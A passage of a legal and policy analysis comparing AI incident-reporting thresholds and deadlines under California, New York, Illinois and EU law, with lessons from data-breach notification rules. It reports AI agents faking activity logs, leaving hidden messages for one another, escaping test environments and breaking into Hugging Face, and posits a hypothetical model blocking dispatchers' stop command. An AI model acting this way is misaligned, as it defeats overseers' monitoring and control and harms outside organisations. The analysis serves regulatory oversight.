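The evidence of deception became public only after the hearing, when the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published the results of an outside investigation in late August. According to Mission Local, METR's report found that the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking an activity log is a fairly direct way to subvert monitoring. A lawyer could argue that the models did not deceive "to subvert" anything, because they were apparently trying to get the answers to the test, but the concealment was at least a means of getting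 those answers.

The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to settle. In OpenAI's favour, nothing suggests that this break-in came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the company's witness said that the test ran with reduced safeguards, under conditions unlike those of normal use. But the condition depends on what the behaviour demonstrates about risk, not on how much harm it did. This event involved both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, which are on the statute's list of routes to catastrophe. The statute doesn't say whether to measure the increase from an earlier model, the developer's last assessment or the state of the industry, and each baseline could give a different answer.

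The deception limb was therefore arguably met if the models were frontier models, though a reasonable lawyer could conclude otherwise. The bright lines in the other three limbs did not cover an important event, and the legislature had drawn two of them deliberately. But the law also had an open-ended limb that could have covered it, and neither OpenAI nor the agency has publicly explained why it didn't. Advocates of standards would have expected the open wording to fill the gap, but it did not. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack, and that investigation could still produce an authoritative reading.

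SB 53 did badly by Diver's measure of transparency. A committee chair, a legislative briefing and two news outlets all described the threshold differently from the statute.

### The same event under other laws

None of the other US texts was in force in July 2026, and some of the foreign ones would not apply to OpenAI. But applying their wording to the same facts shows that a few words can determine whether an event must be reported.

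| Text | Would it require a report of the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not under the three limbs that require harm; arguable under the deception limb |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the same as California |
| US FRONTIER bill | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Depends on whether the harm was "serious" or infringed fundamental-rights law |
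| EU Code of Practice | Very probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Korea's financial-sector guidelines | Only for financial firms, and only if they judged that systemic risk might follow |

New York uses California's definition, but under the text published by the New York State Senate, the duty to report also arises when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer with good evidence of falsified logs therefore couldn't wait for certainty, but it would still have to decide whether the falsification showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

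Illinois follows the same model. Its definition has the same exclusions as those in the other two states, including one for information that is already public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine says the main duties of large developers, including incident reporting, begin at the start of 2028.

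The FRONTIER bill in the US House of Representatives drops the injury condition for loss of control as well as for weight theft, so three of its four triggers require no harm. The bill, like SB 53, doesn't define "loss of control". Models that leave their test environment and attack a stranger's systems have escaped control in any ordinary sense. But a developer could argue otherwise from the factors that OpenAI's witness listed, because the models were pursuing the objective they had been given and the company eventually stopped them.

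Anthropic's incidents would be harder to classify under the bill. Its witness stressed that the company's model, Claude, had not broken out of anything, because a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the test connected to the internet. Claude then entered the systems of three real organisations. Two companies could honestly disagree about whether a developer has lost control of a model that used access it was mistakenly given. Removing the injury condition makes the limb much wider, but the decision then depends entirely on an undefined phrase.

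Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no minimum number of victims or financial loss, so it can cover much smaller events than California's catastrophe provision. For the Hugging Face break-in, the developer would have to decide whether the damage to a company's systems was serious harm to property, or whether any access to personal data infringed fundamental rights.

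The fundamental-rights category is especially hard to apply. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation, work out what infringes each one, and then find signs of infringement that it could observe in its own data. Herbosch reasonably reads the Act as requiring a report of this event, but a company could contest that reading on several grounds. For example, at least one of the models was unreleased, and the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

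The Code of Practice's reporting schedule lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, as a separate class, while Article 3(49) does not. The voluntary Code therefore gives developers clearer guidance on these breaches than the law it explains, although "serious" remains a matter of judgment.

Korea's guidelines instead call for financial firms to report an AI incident that may escalate into systemic risk, even if the harm hasn't happened yet. A bank that depended on Hugging Face might have had to consider reporting, while OpenAI would not. The wording suits early warning, but almost any incident may escalate, so the firm has to decide how likely escalation must be before it reports.

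### Near misses and irreversible harm

Before the Hugging Face break-in, Gomez and colleagues tested escalation criteria, which determine whether an incident goes to a higher authority. They reduced 27 candidate factors from AI law and other fields to eight criteria, applied these to ten incidents, and varied the facts to see when the outcome changed. Under their framework, five incidents qualified for escalation, two warranted an alert and three were discarded. The sample was small, and the researchers were testing their own framework, which they had designed for international coordination rather than for a reporting law. The exercise is more useful for exposing gaps in existing laws. Schwab and colleagues summarise three: no duty to report near misses, no route for irreversible harm, and no way to add up related small incidents.

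One near miss was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at two to three on a five-point scale and the potential harm at four to five. A threshold based on actual harm would treat the incident as minor, even though it could have caused severe harm.

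Thresholds based on results also depend on information that a developer may never have. A developer can see that someone has stolen a model's weights but not what the thief does next. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only when it results in death or injury, which may happen years later in another country. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" because the developer sees the hazard and other people see the harm, but neither can connect the two. Their paper says California's weight-theft provision also covers property damage, but the enacted text covers only death and bodily injury, so the gap is wider than they suggest.

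A duty to report near misses can rely on a fixed list of events, so that nobody has to judge what could have happened. The World Health Organization's rules list diseases and set no minimum harm for smallpox, so a country must notify the organisation of even a single case. Gomez and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, with immediate escalation for help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of developer control.

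Some of those categories are easier to apply than others. "Loss of control" is again hard to define. A duty to report whenever a model enters an outsider's computer system without permission would be closer to the smallpox rule, and would cover both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three cases without requiring anyone to estimate catastrophic risk.

Such a rule would also cover trivial events, though how many is uncertain. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. Anthropic told the California hearing that it had found its three cases by searching about 141,000 test records. The two figures measure different things, which suggests that the number of reports, and so the regulator's workload, would depend largely on how the category is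 worded.

A reporting threshold can also miss failures that do little damage at first but can't be reversed, such as the copying of model weights. Gleason, a scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the same hearing that once a model's weights are available for download, its developer can't add safeguards, withdraw access or see how people use it. Stolen weights that spread online would present the same problem. Gomez and colleagues therefore treat irreversibility as a separate criterion. They ask, in order, whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and undo the effects on society.

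California's threshold does not consider irreversibility, so a theft of weights that injures nobody falls outside it even if the theft is permanent. The EU uses irreversibility to narrow its threshold, since a disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. A provider could therefore argue that a long power cut did not count because the power came back.

### Adding up small incidents

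SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm from "a single incident". If a fault causes $100 million of damage on each of eleven occasions, the total exceeds $1 billion, but a developer could count each occasion as a separate incident and never reach that threshold. Gomez and colleagues found no working method for combining incidents in the EU AI Act either.

The paper's clearest example is Grok, a chatbot whose users generated sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The paper rates a single image at two or three on the severity scale and the whole pattern at four or five. Rating the whole pattern took some judgment, since the paper also reports that the case did not reach level four in any one category of harm against the scale's quantified descriptions. Those descriptions had no good measure for distress or loss of dignity.

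European financial law shows how to write aggregation as a rule. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and a supplementary regulation defines "major" with several numbers. The thresholds that Gomez and colleagues cite include:

- more than 10% of a service's users, or more than 100,000 clients
- a duration of more than 24 hours
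- effects in two or more EU member states
- a cost of more than €100,000.

Broadly, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and passes at least two of the thresholds. A successful malicious intrusion that may cause data loss can qualify without passing two. Using several measures makes it less likely that a serious event will be excluded because it scores low on one of them, as happened under California's definition with an attack that injured nobody.

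The regulation also treats incidents that are individually too small to report as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Firms must check for such patterns every month. In a hypothetical example, a software fault interrupts a bank's payment service three times in five months. Each failure affects a different 4% of clients and costs €40,000, so none is reportable on its own. Together they affect 12% of clients and cost €120,000, which passes two thresholds, so the bank must report them.

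The same method could have linked Anthropic's three break-ins, which all followed from test environments that had internet access by mistake. It would still require some judgment, because the firm decides what the root cause was and could avoid a report by describing similar failures as having different causes. But what caused a failure is a narrower question than whether catastrophic risk has materially increased, and an inspector with access to the technical records could check the firm's answer.

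DORA's numerical thresholds depend on information that financial firms already have, such as client lists and transaction records. AI developers have no agreed equivalent for many kinds of harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This pattern has no start date or single cause, so there is no clear basis for counting it as one incident or as 500,000. A threshold would either include it and be permanently exceeded, or leave it out.

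For harms of this kind, Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on change. Banks already compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could similarly report when the share of conversations showing a defined harm rises sharply or stays high for a set period. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure and then measure it continuously, whereas their current figures come from occasional studies. Without common definitions, each company will in effect choose its own normal level, and therefore its own reporting threshold.

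## The clock: when it starts and how long it runs

Even with a fixed 72-hour deadline, a company can dispute when the 72 hours began. In the AI laws, the test for starting the clock is usually a flexible standard.

### What starts the clock

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it. The reporting section of the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't define "discovering." A developer might discover an incident when an engineer first sees the model misbehave, or only when the company concludes that the event meets every part of the legal definition. These dates can be far apart, because most of the definition requires harm. A developer that knows it has lost control of a model, but not whether anybody was hurt, can argue that it hasn't discovered a critical safety incident yet.

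Illinois counts 72 hours from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring. The clock can therefore start before the developer concludes that there was an incident. If it has a log of its model ignoring its operators and an email about an injured patient, the 72 hours have probably begun, even if its lawyers are still discussing whether the event meets the definition of an incident.

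New York uses the same test but adds an alternative. The text IRMI quotes gives the developer 72 hours from either "a determination" that an incident has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. It doesn't specify which date counts if they differ, but the earlier one probably does. A developer might claim the later date, but that would make the reasonable-belief clause nearly pointless, because a company normally has good grounds for a belief before it makes a formal determination.

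A company can postpone discovery by investigating slowly. It can let a committee that meets once a month decide whether an event was a "loss of control", or avoid asking a hospital what happened to a patient. The reasonable-belief test prevents the first kind of delay, because the clock no longer depends on the committee's conclusion, but not the second, because the developer must still learn the facts before the clock starts. None of the three state laws starts the clock when a careful developer would have discovered the incident. A drafter could add such a test, but companies and regulators would then argue about what a careful developer would have done.

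Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a related objection to the state laws in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or showed increased risk until someone investigates, yet the purpose of reporting is to get that information to the government. They also warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if a duty applies only when they carry one out and the law sets no minimum for those assessments. A rule that starts the clock based on the company's own findings creates the same incentive.

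### Whose knowledge counts

The reporting provisions of the state laws refer to what the "developer" discovers or learns, but a developer is a company with many employees. The Hugging Face break-in shows how much this can matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give several dates on which somebody at the company learned something important:

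- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided not to stop the test.
- 5 July: the company opened a security incident after an outage. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or realise how significant the agents' communication was.
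- 19 July: another alert led to the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity.
- 20 July: investigators connected that activity to the break-in at Hugging Face.

The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so nobody could have discovered the break-in in May or June. But agents had already got around the limits on their test environment. If a law had required that escape to be reported within 15 days of discovery, the report would have been due by mid-June, on 12 July, on 20 July or on 3 August, depending on whose knowledge counted as discovery. The earliest and latest of these dates are about seven weeks apart, more than three times the 15-day period.

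A court would normally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, which favours the early dates. That gives companies a reason to teach staff to pass on warnings quickly, but the clock could start before anyone who understands the law has heard of the event. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company could gain time by not telling them. A drafter could avoid both problems by listing the staff whose knowledge starts the clock, such as safety, security and legal staff. Under that test, the on-call staff who handled the June alert would probably have counted.

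### How Article 73 combines a standard with a rule

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report incidents "immediately" and also sets fixed time limits, and the deadline is whichever comes first. How much a provider must know before it has to report immediately depends on the type of incident.

| Type of incident | When the provider must report immediately | Outer limit, counted from awareness |
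|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | Once it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |
| Death of a person | Once the provider or deployer establishes a causal relationship, or as soon as it suspects one | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | On becoming aware of it, with no causal finding mentioned | 2 days |

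The fixed limit sets the latest date the standard allows, so a provider has to report by then even if its investigation takes months. SB 53 has no equivalent of "immediately". A California developer that fully understands an incident on day one can lawfully wait until day 15 to report it, unless the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The main 15-day period must also "take account of the severity" of the incident. A provider should presumably report a crippling injury sooner than a damaged building, but the Act doesn't specify how much sooner. The Act requires less certainty for a death, where suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report.

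An incident counts as serious only if the system led to certain kinds of harm, so a provider could argue that it doesn't meet the awareness test until it knows the system led to the harm. But once it knows that, it has to report immediately, so the 15-day limit would have almost no use. The limit makes more sense if awareness means knowing about the harm and that the system may have played a part in it.

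The outer limit can also start, "where applicable", when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A hospital could know about an injury for several days before the provider, the company that built the system, hears of it. Starting the clock when the hospital finds out prevents the two from gaining time by communicating slowly, but it seems harsh on a provider that nobody has told.

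Under the Commission's draft guidance, an indirect link between an AI system and the harm is enough to establish causation, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). For example, a system might misread a medical case, and the patient might be harmed only after a doctor acts on the result. The provider therefore can't delay its report while it works out whether the doctor was also at fault.

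Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report, and it also encourages early reporting by restricting how providers investigate. A provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, so an engineer who wants to take the system apart has a reason to want the report filed early.

### One incident under four laws

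In this hypothetical example from 2028, a frontier developer sells a European city an ambulance dispatch system built on the developer's own frontier model. Assume that all four laws apply and that no other EU reporting law applies in place of Article 73.

- Hour 0, first anomaly: the model overrides a dispatcher and sends an ambulance away from a stroke patient. An engineer at the developer sees an error and takes it for a network fault.
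- Hour 24, internal alert: the ambulance service tells the developer's safety team that the model ignored a dispatcher and that the patient is in intensive care. The team switches the system off, which ends any imminent danger.
- Hour 120, confirmed cause: engineers find that the model had blocked the dispatchers' stop command.
- Hour 480, confirmed harm: the hospital concludes that the delay left the patient with lasting brain damage.

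For each law, the table gives a strict reading and the most developer-friendly reading that still seems defensible. A day counts as 24 hours.

| Law | Deadline on a strict reading | Latest defensible deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Hour 384 (15 days from the alert) | Hour 840 (15 days from confirmed harm) |
| New York RAISE Act | Hour 96 (72 hours from the alert) | Hour 192 (72 hours from confirmed cause) |
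| Illinois SB 315 | Hour 96 (72 hours from the alert) | Hour 192 (72 hours from confirmed cause) |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Immediately after hour 24 | Immediately after hour 120 |

In California, the developer can argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when it knew about both the loss of control and the resulting injury. That argument is much weaker in New York and Illinois. By hour 120, the developer knows that it lost control of the model, that an ambulance came late as a result and that the patient is in intensive care. Those facts are enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even without the hospital's final conclusion. If New York let the developer choose the date of its formal determination, the deadline could move to hour 552.

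The outer limit in Article 73 would fall at hour 384, but it has no effect here because the developer finds the cause long before then. If the ambulance service had known about the patient's condition since hour 12 and its knowledge counted, the limit would fall at hour 372. If the patient had died before the alert, the developer would have had to report as soon as it suspected the system, probably at hour 24, and the outer limit would have been hour 264.

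In this example, the latest deadlines in California and Illinois are 27 days apart. The different starting tests account for 15 of those days, and the different periods (15 days against three) account for the other 12. California would therefore bring its latest deadline forward more by adopting the reasonable-belief test and keeping its 15-day period, which would move the deadline to day 20, than by keeping "discovering" and cutting the period to 72 hours, which would move it to day 23.

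This depends on the hospital taking a long time to confirm the harm. If it had done so on day ten, the starting test would have accounted for only five days. The periods differ by 12 days, so the starting test matters more than the length of the period whenever full confirmation comes more than 12 days after reasonable belief. A gap that long seems likely where the developer's logs show the cause but only outsiders can see the harm.

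### How long the period should run

A report is most useful to emergency responders in the first hours, when the people writing it know least. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a 72-hour report would have been due on 23 July and a 15-day report on 4 August. According to news stories collected by the AI Incident Database, it emerged on 28 July that the agents had also compromised a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and accounts at other services. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gave evidence that training might have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the break-in.

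A 72-hour report would therefore probably have left out some of the victims. A 15-day report would have come three weeks before the published explanation. Hugging Face needed a warning on 11 July, but no reporting law could have helped then because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed. But the difference between 23 July and 4 August could have mattered to any customers of other services who were still exposed.

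Arnold and Llerena think that only a small group of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response, and that many others, including events like the Hugging Face break-in, could have later deadlines so that companies can focus on containing the problem. Later deadlines seem right for the full explanation of an incident, but the case for them is less convincing for the initial notice that one has happened, since a developer often can't know in the first few days whether other organisations are affected.

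The conflict arises because one report has to serve two purposes. Its value to responders falls as time passes, while its value to people who want to learn what went wrong rises. A law that requires a single report therefore has to set a compromise date. A law that requires a short notice early and a full report later gets roughly the response value of an early report and the learning value of a late one. Requiring both makes sense if the gain over the best single date outweighs the work of writing and reading the extra report.

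### Staged reporting

Staged reporting applies this idea by requiring a short early notice and then fuller reports at fixed later dates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report later, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

For general-purpose AI, the most detailed schedule is in the voluntary Code of Practice, whose text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A signatory's first report is due, "save in exceptional circumstances", within:

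- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

These periods run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

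The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses, can come later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the duty as reporting what is known, and a signatory that lacks some of the information records that it is missing.

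In the ambulance example, the developer learns of its model's involvement at hour 24, so its first report is due by day 16. If it files on day 16, an update is due by day 44. If it finishes its corrective measures on day 60, the final report is due by day 120. Under the three state laws, by contrast, a developer may amend its first report but doesn't have to, so the state might never learn the cause. Article 73 provides for a complete report after an incomplete one but sets no date for it.

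Even the Code's schedule ends with a flexible standard. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether it has done this, but it gains little by delaying because it must keep sending updates until the incident is resolved.

Staged reporting takes more work than a single filing. An incident that stays unresolved for six months after the first report requires about eight reports: the first, six updates and the final one. Some of the people writing the early reports will also be trying to contain the incident. Companies can reduce the paperwork by combining similar incidents that occur within the reporting period, but they must keep the relevant records for at least five years.

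Early reports will also contain mistakes, and a company may fear that a regulator or claimant will compare them with its later reports. Under Article 73, the authority must also take appropriate measures within seven days of a notification. According to Latham & Watkins, these can include a recall or withdrawal from the market. A provider that files an incomplete report on day two could face such a decision by day nine, before it has found the cause. A law can reduce these problems by requiring very little at first. Where fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one.

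### The case for leaving the clock open

A fixed limit permits a company to wait until the last day. If a developer has 15 days and expects no benefit from filing on day three, its lawyers may well spend the remaining 12 refining the wording. A duty to report "without undue delay", as in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, does not permit this. It also lets the deadline vary with the danger, which a short list of fixed deadlines cannot fully do. A developer whose model is attacking a hospital network should report within minutes, while one that discovers an old and harmless failure can reasonably check the facts first.

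But such wording is harder to enforce, and it can leave the public unable to tell whether a report was late. This happened with the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stayed quiet about the incident for weeks. On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026). But *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) pointed out that neither the Commission nor OpenAI disclosed when the report arrived. The weeks of public silence don't show that the report was late, because OpenAI could have told the Commission privately much earlier.

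A numerical deadline would not have revealed the filing date either, but the Commission could have simply compared that date with the deadline, and journalists could have asked whether the report was filed on time.

The wiki case also offers some support for open wording. Hennis, who writes for an AI training company, argues that the event didn't clearly meet the legal definition of a serious incident, yet OpenAI reported it anyway. That looks like the caution that defenders of flexible standards expect, though OpenAI may have filed only once it knew the story was coming out. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company filed no formal report in a different case, known as RubyGems. It also notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an event must be. With both the threshold and the deadline open, the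 Commission would have to show that an event was serious enough to report before it could argue that the report was late.

Enforcement could clarify what counts as "undue" delay. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Until a case produces a published decision on delay, signatories of the Code can use its day counts as a guide, but other developers have no guidance beyond the word "undue".

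## What deadlines have done in cyber-breach reporting

Legislatures have tried both fixed deadlines and flexible standards in laws on stolen and leaked data for more than twenty years. California's breach notification law, the first in the US, took effect in 2003 and set no fixed deadline. Later laws set deadlines ranging from four hours to 60 days. There is plenty of evidence on how many reports companies file under these laws, but much less on how quickly.

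### US state laws

Every US state and the District of Columbia requires companies to tell people when somebody has taken their personal data. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of laws enacted by 1 January 2026, found that 31 of these 51 jurisdictions use wording such as "without unreasonable delay". The other 20 set a deadline of 30 days (five states), 45 days (ten) or 60 days (five).

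Recent changes have favoured short, fixed periods. Washington State cut its limit from 45 days to 30 in March 2020. In 2025 California passed SB 446, which replaced the standard of "most expedient time possible" with a 30-day limit. If a breach affects at least 500 residents, the company must also notify the attorney general within 15 days of telling consumers.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group that supported SB 446, calls the older wording unenforceable. Its main evidence is that only about 10% of the California notices from 2020 to 2025 for which it had both dates came within 30 days of the breach. But SB 446's 30-day deadline runs from discovery. If a company discovers on 1 May that somebody broke in on 1 March, and writes to its customers on 20 May, it meets the deadline because it has taken 19 days from discovery, even though 80 days have passed since the breach. The 10%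 figure therefore reflects both slow detection and slow notification, and a notification deadline addresses only the second.

The fixed limits also allow more delay than the stated number of days. Washington's statute, reproduced in Justia's *2023 Revised Code of Washington* (2023), requires notice without unreasonable delay and within 30 days of discovery, but it makes an exception for delay due to "any measures necessary to determine the scope of the breach". California's new law has a similar exception. The exception is understandable, because a company can't notify customers it hasn't identified yet, but an unfinished investigation is also the excuse a slow company is most likely to give.

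Enforcers as well as legislators can set a numerical deadline. *WHEN do you have to notify by* (Dissent, 2018) listed Indiana under 30 days in its table of state deadlines because of the state attorney general's practice on opening investigations. Indiana has since added a 45-day limit to its statute. Companies there were arguably under more pressure from the earlier flexible standard, as the attorney general applied it, than they are from the fixed deadline.

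There seems to be no good causal study of whether a fixed deadline shortens the time between discovery and notice. No one appears to have measured whether notices bunch just before the limit, either. Washington's deadline change is hard to study because the same law widened the state's definition of personal information, which also changed the mix of reported breaches.

California's switch to a fixed deadline is a better opportunity to measure the effect. A researcher could compare delays there before and after January 2026 with delays over the same years in states that kept the open wording. The researcher could also plot notices by days since discovery and check whether they bunch around days 25 to 30 in California but not in the other states. But companies supply their own discovery dates. If they respond to the deadline by declaring discovery later, delays would appear to fall even though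 customers heard no sooner.

### The 60-day limit for health data

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires hospitals, insurers and similar organisations to notify patients without unreasonable delay and at most 60 days after discovering a breach. The 60 days are only an outer limit, like the deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act. Health Data Management's *Washington State shortens notice deadline after breaches* notes that states can impose shorter limits, but Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that 33 states exempt organisations that HIPAA already covers.

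HIPAA's rule for when the reporting period starts addresses a weakness in the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under HIPAA, an organisation discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. An employee's knowledge counts as the organisation's, unless that employee committed the breach. Under such a rule, an AI developer whose on-call staff saw a warning in June couldn't claim that it discovered the incident only when it investigated in July, though it could still argue that the warning revealed too little.

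The fixed limit has also made some cases easy to prove. In 2017 Presence Health, an Illinois hospital network, paid $475,000 in the US health department's first settlement over late notification alone. It had taken roughly 100 days to report a breach that affected 836 people. The department didn't have to show that the delay was unreasonable or had hurt anybody.

### Whether faster notices help

The *2024 Data Breach Report* from the Washington State Attorney General's Office recommends that the legislature cut the deadline from 30 days to three. It argues that people who learn of identity theft early lose less. In a 2006 survey, 30% of victims who discovered the misuse after six months or more had to spend at least $1,000, compared with 10% of those who found it sooner.

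These figures support telling people within months, but they offer little help in choosing between 30 days and three days. They also measure when victims noticed the misuse, not when a company wrote to them. Thefts noticed quickly may differ in other ways from those that stay hidden for a year. The office also cites the EU's 72-hour limit and a planned US one as precedents, but both are deadlines for telling an authority. EU law sets no fixed deadline for telling the people affected and requires only that it happen "without undue delay".

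There are better studies of breach laws as a whole, but they disagree. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, used data from 2005 to 2019 on the 50 states and the District of Columbia to compare outcomes after a state adopted a law with outcomes over the same years in states without one. The study found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no lasting fall in the misuse of data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* made the same kind of comparison for individual firms and found significantly fewer breaches after the laws took effect. The results may differ because one study analyzed states and the other firms, but given the disagreement, it isn't safe to assume that a notification duty improves security by itself.

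Kesari (2024) studied how different provisions of the laws affected reports of identity theft. According to the abstract on Public Citizen's blog, a basic duty to disclose had a small effect, while a duty to notify state regulators cut reports by about 10%. Laws without an exemption for low-risk breaches raised reports by 4%. This may be because people who get many unimportant letters stop reading them. Or people who receive a letter may check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, in which case the extra reports don't indicate extra harm.

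The 10% result is more interesting for the design of a reporting duty. It suggests that who receives a report can matter more than whether customers hear of the event at all, and an AI reporting law mostly requires telling an authority. But these results concern recipients and thresholds, so they don't support a deadline of any particular length.

### The GDPR's 72 hours

Article 33 of the GDPR combines a fixed deadline with a flexible standard for which breaches to report. A company must notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A late notification must explain the delay, and the company can supply information in phases. The company must also document every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the authority can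 check its decisions. The AI laws have no close equivalent of this documentation requirement.

The number of notifications has kept growing. DLA Piper, a law firm that surveys the European authorities every year, counted an average of 363 a day in the year to January 2025 and 443 a day in the following year, or about 160,000 for the year. Many concern small mistakes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 7,781 valid notifications in 2024, and half involved correspondence sent to the wrong recipient.

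Regulators noticed over-reporting within months of the deadline taking effect. In September 2018 James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection authority, said its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. He said some companies were over-reporting because they wanted to be transparent or to manage their own risk, or because they thought they had to report everything.

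Over-notification under the GDPR fits Calfee and Craswell's result that people over-comply when the law is unclear and they face a real chance of a large penalty. Failing to notify can cost a company €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, while an unnecessary notification takes an hour or two of work. Article 33 adds to the effect because it makes reporting the default and leaves the company to justify not reporting. The short deadline may also contribute, since a company that can't finish assessing the risk in three days has good reason to file anyway. Nobody seems to have separated these causes, so over-notification is weak evidence against fixed deadlines in particular.

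There seems to be no EU-wide figure for the share of breach notifications that arrive late, but one fine shows how an authority handled a late one. Booking.com learned of a breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, and the Dutch authority fined it €475,000 for being 22 days late. Once the authority had established when Booking.com learned of the breach, it could calculate the delay by subtraction.

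The main issue in the other case was establishing that date. A contractor working for Twitter's US company received a report of a software bug in late December 2018. The US company's staff recognised it as a possible data breach on 3 January 2019, but the Irish subsidiary that was legally responsible heard only on 7 January and notified the Irish authority the next day. The subsidiary counted from 7 January, but the authority held that it ought to have been aware by 3 January at the latest, because a communication failure inside the group had caused the delay. It fined the subsidiary €450,000. "Aware" therefore includes some of what a company should have known, although this isn't stated in the text.

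Guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, has made the term "aware" easier to apply. A company is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data, and it may investigate briefly before that point. The guidance makes the start of the GDPR's reporting period clearer than the law's text does, but only because regulators had thousands of similar breaches to learn from.

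### The proposal to relax it

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus, to extend the Article 33 deadline from 72 hours to 96 and to require companies to notify the authority only of breaches "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025). The AI part of the Omnibus became law in July 2026, but the data part, which contains these changes, has not.

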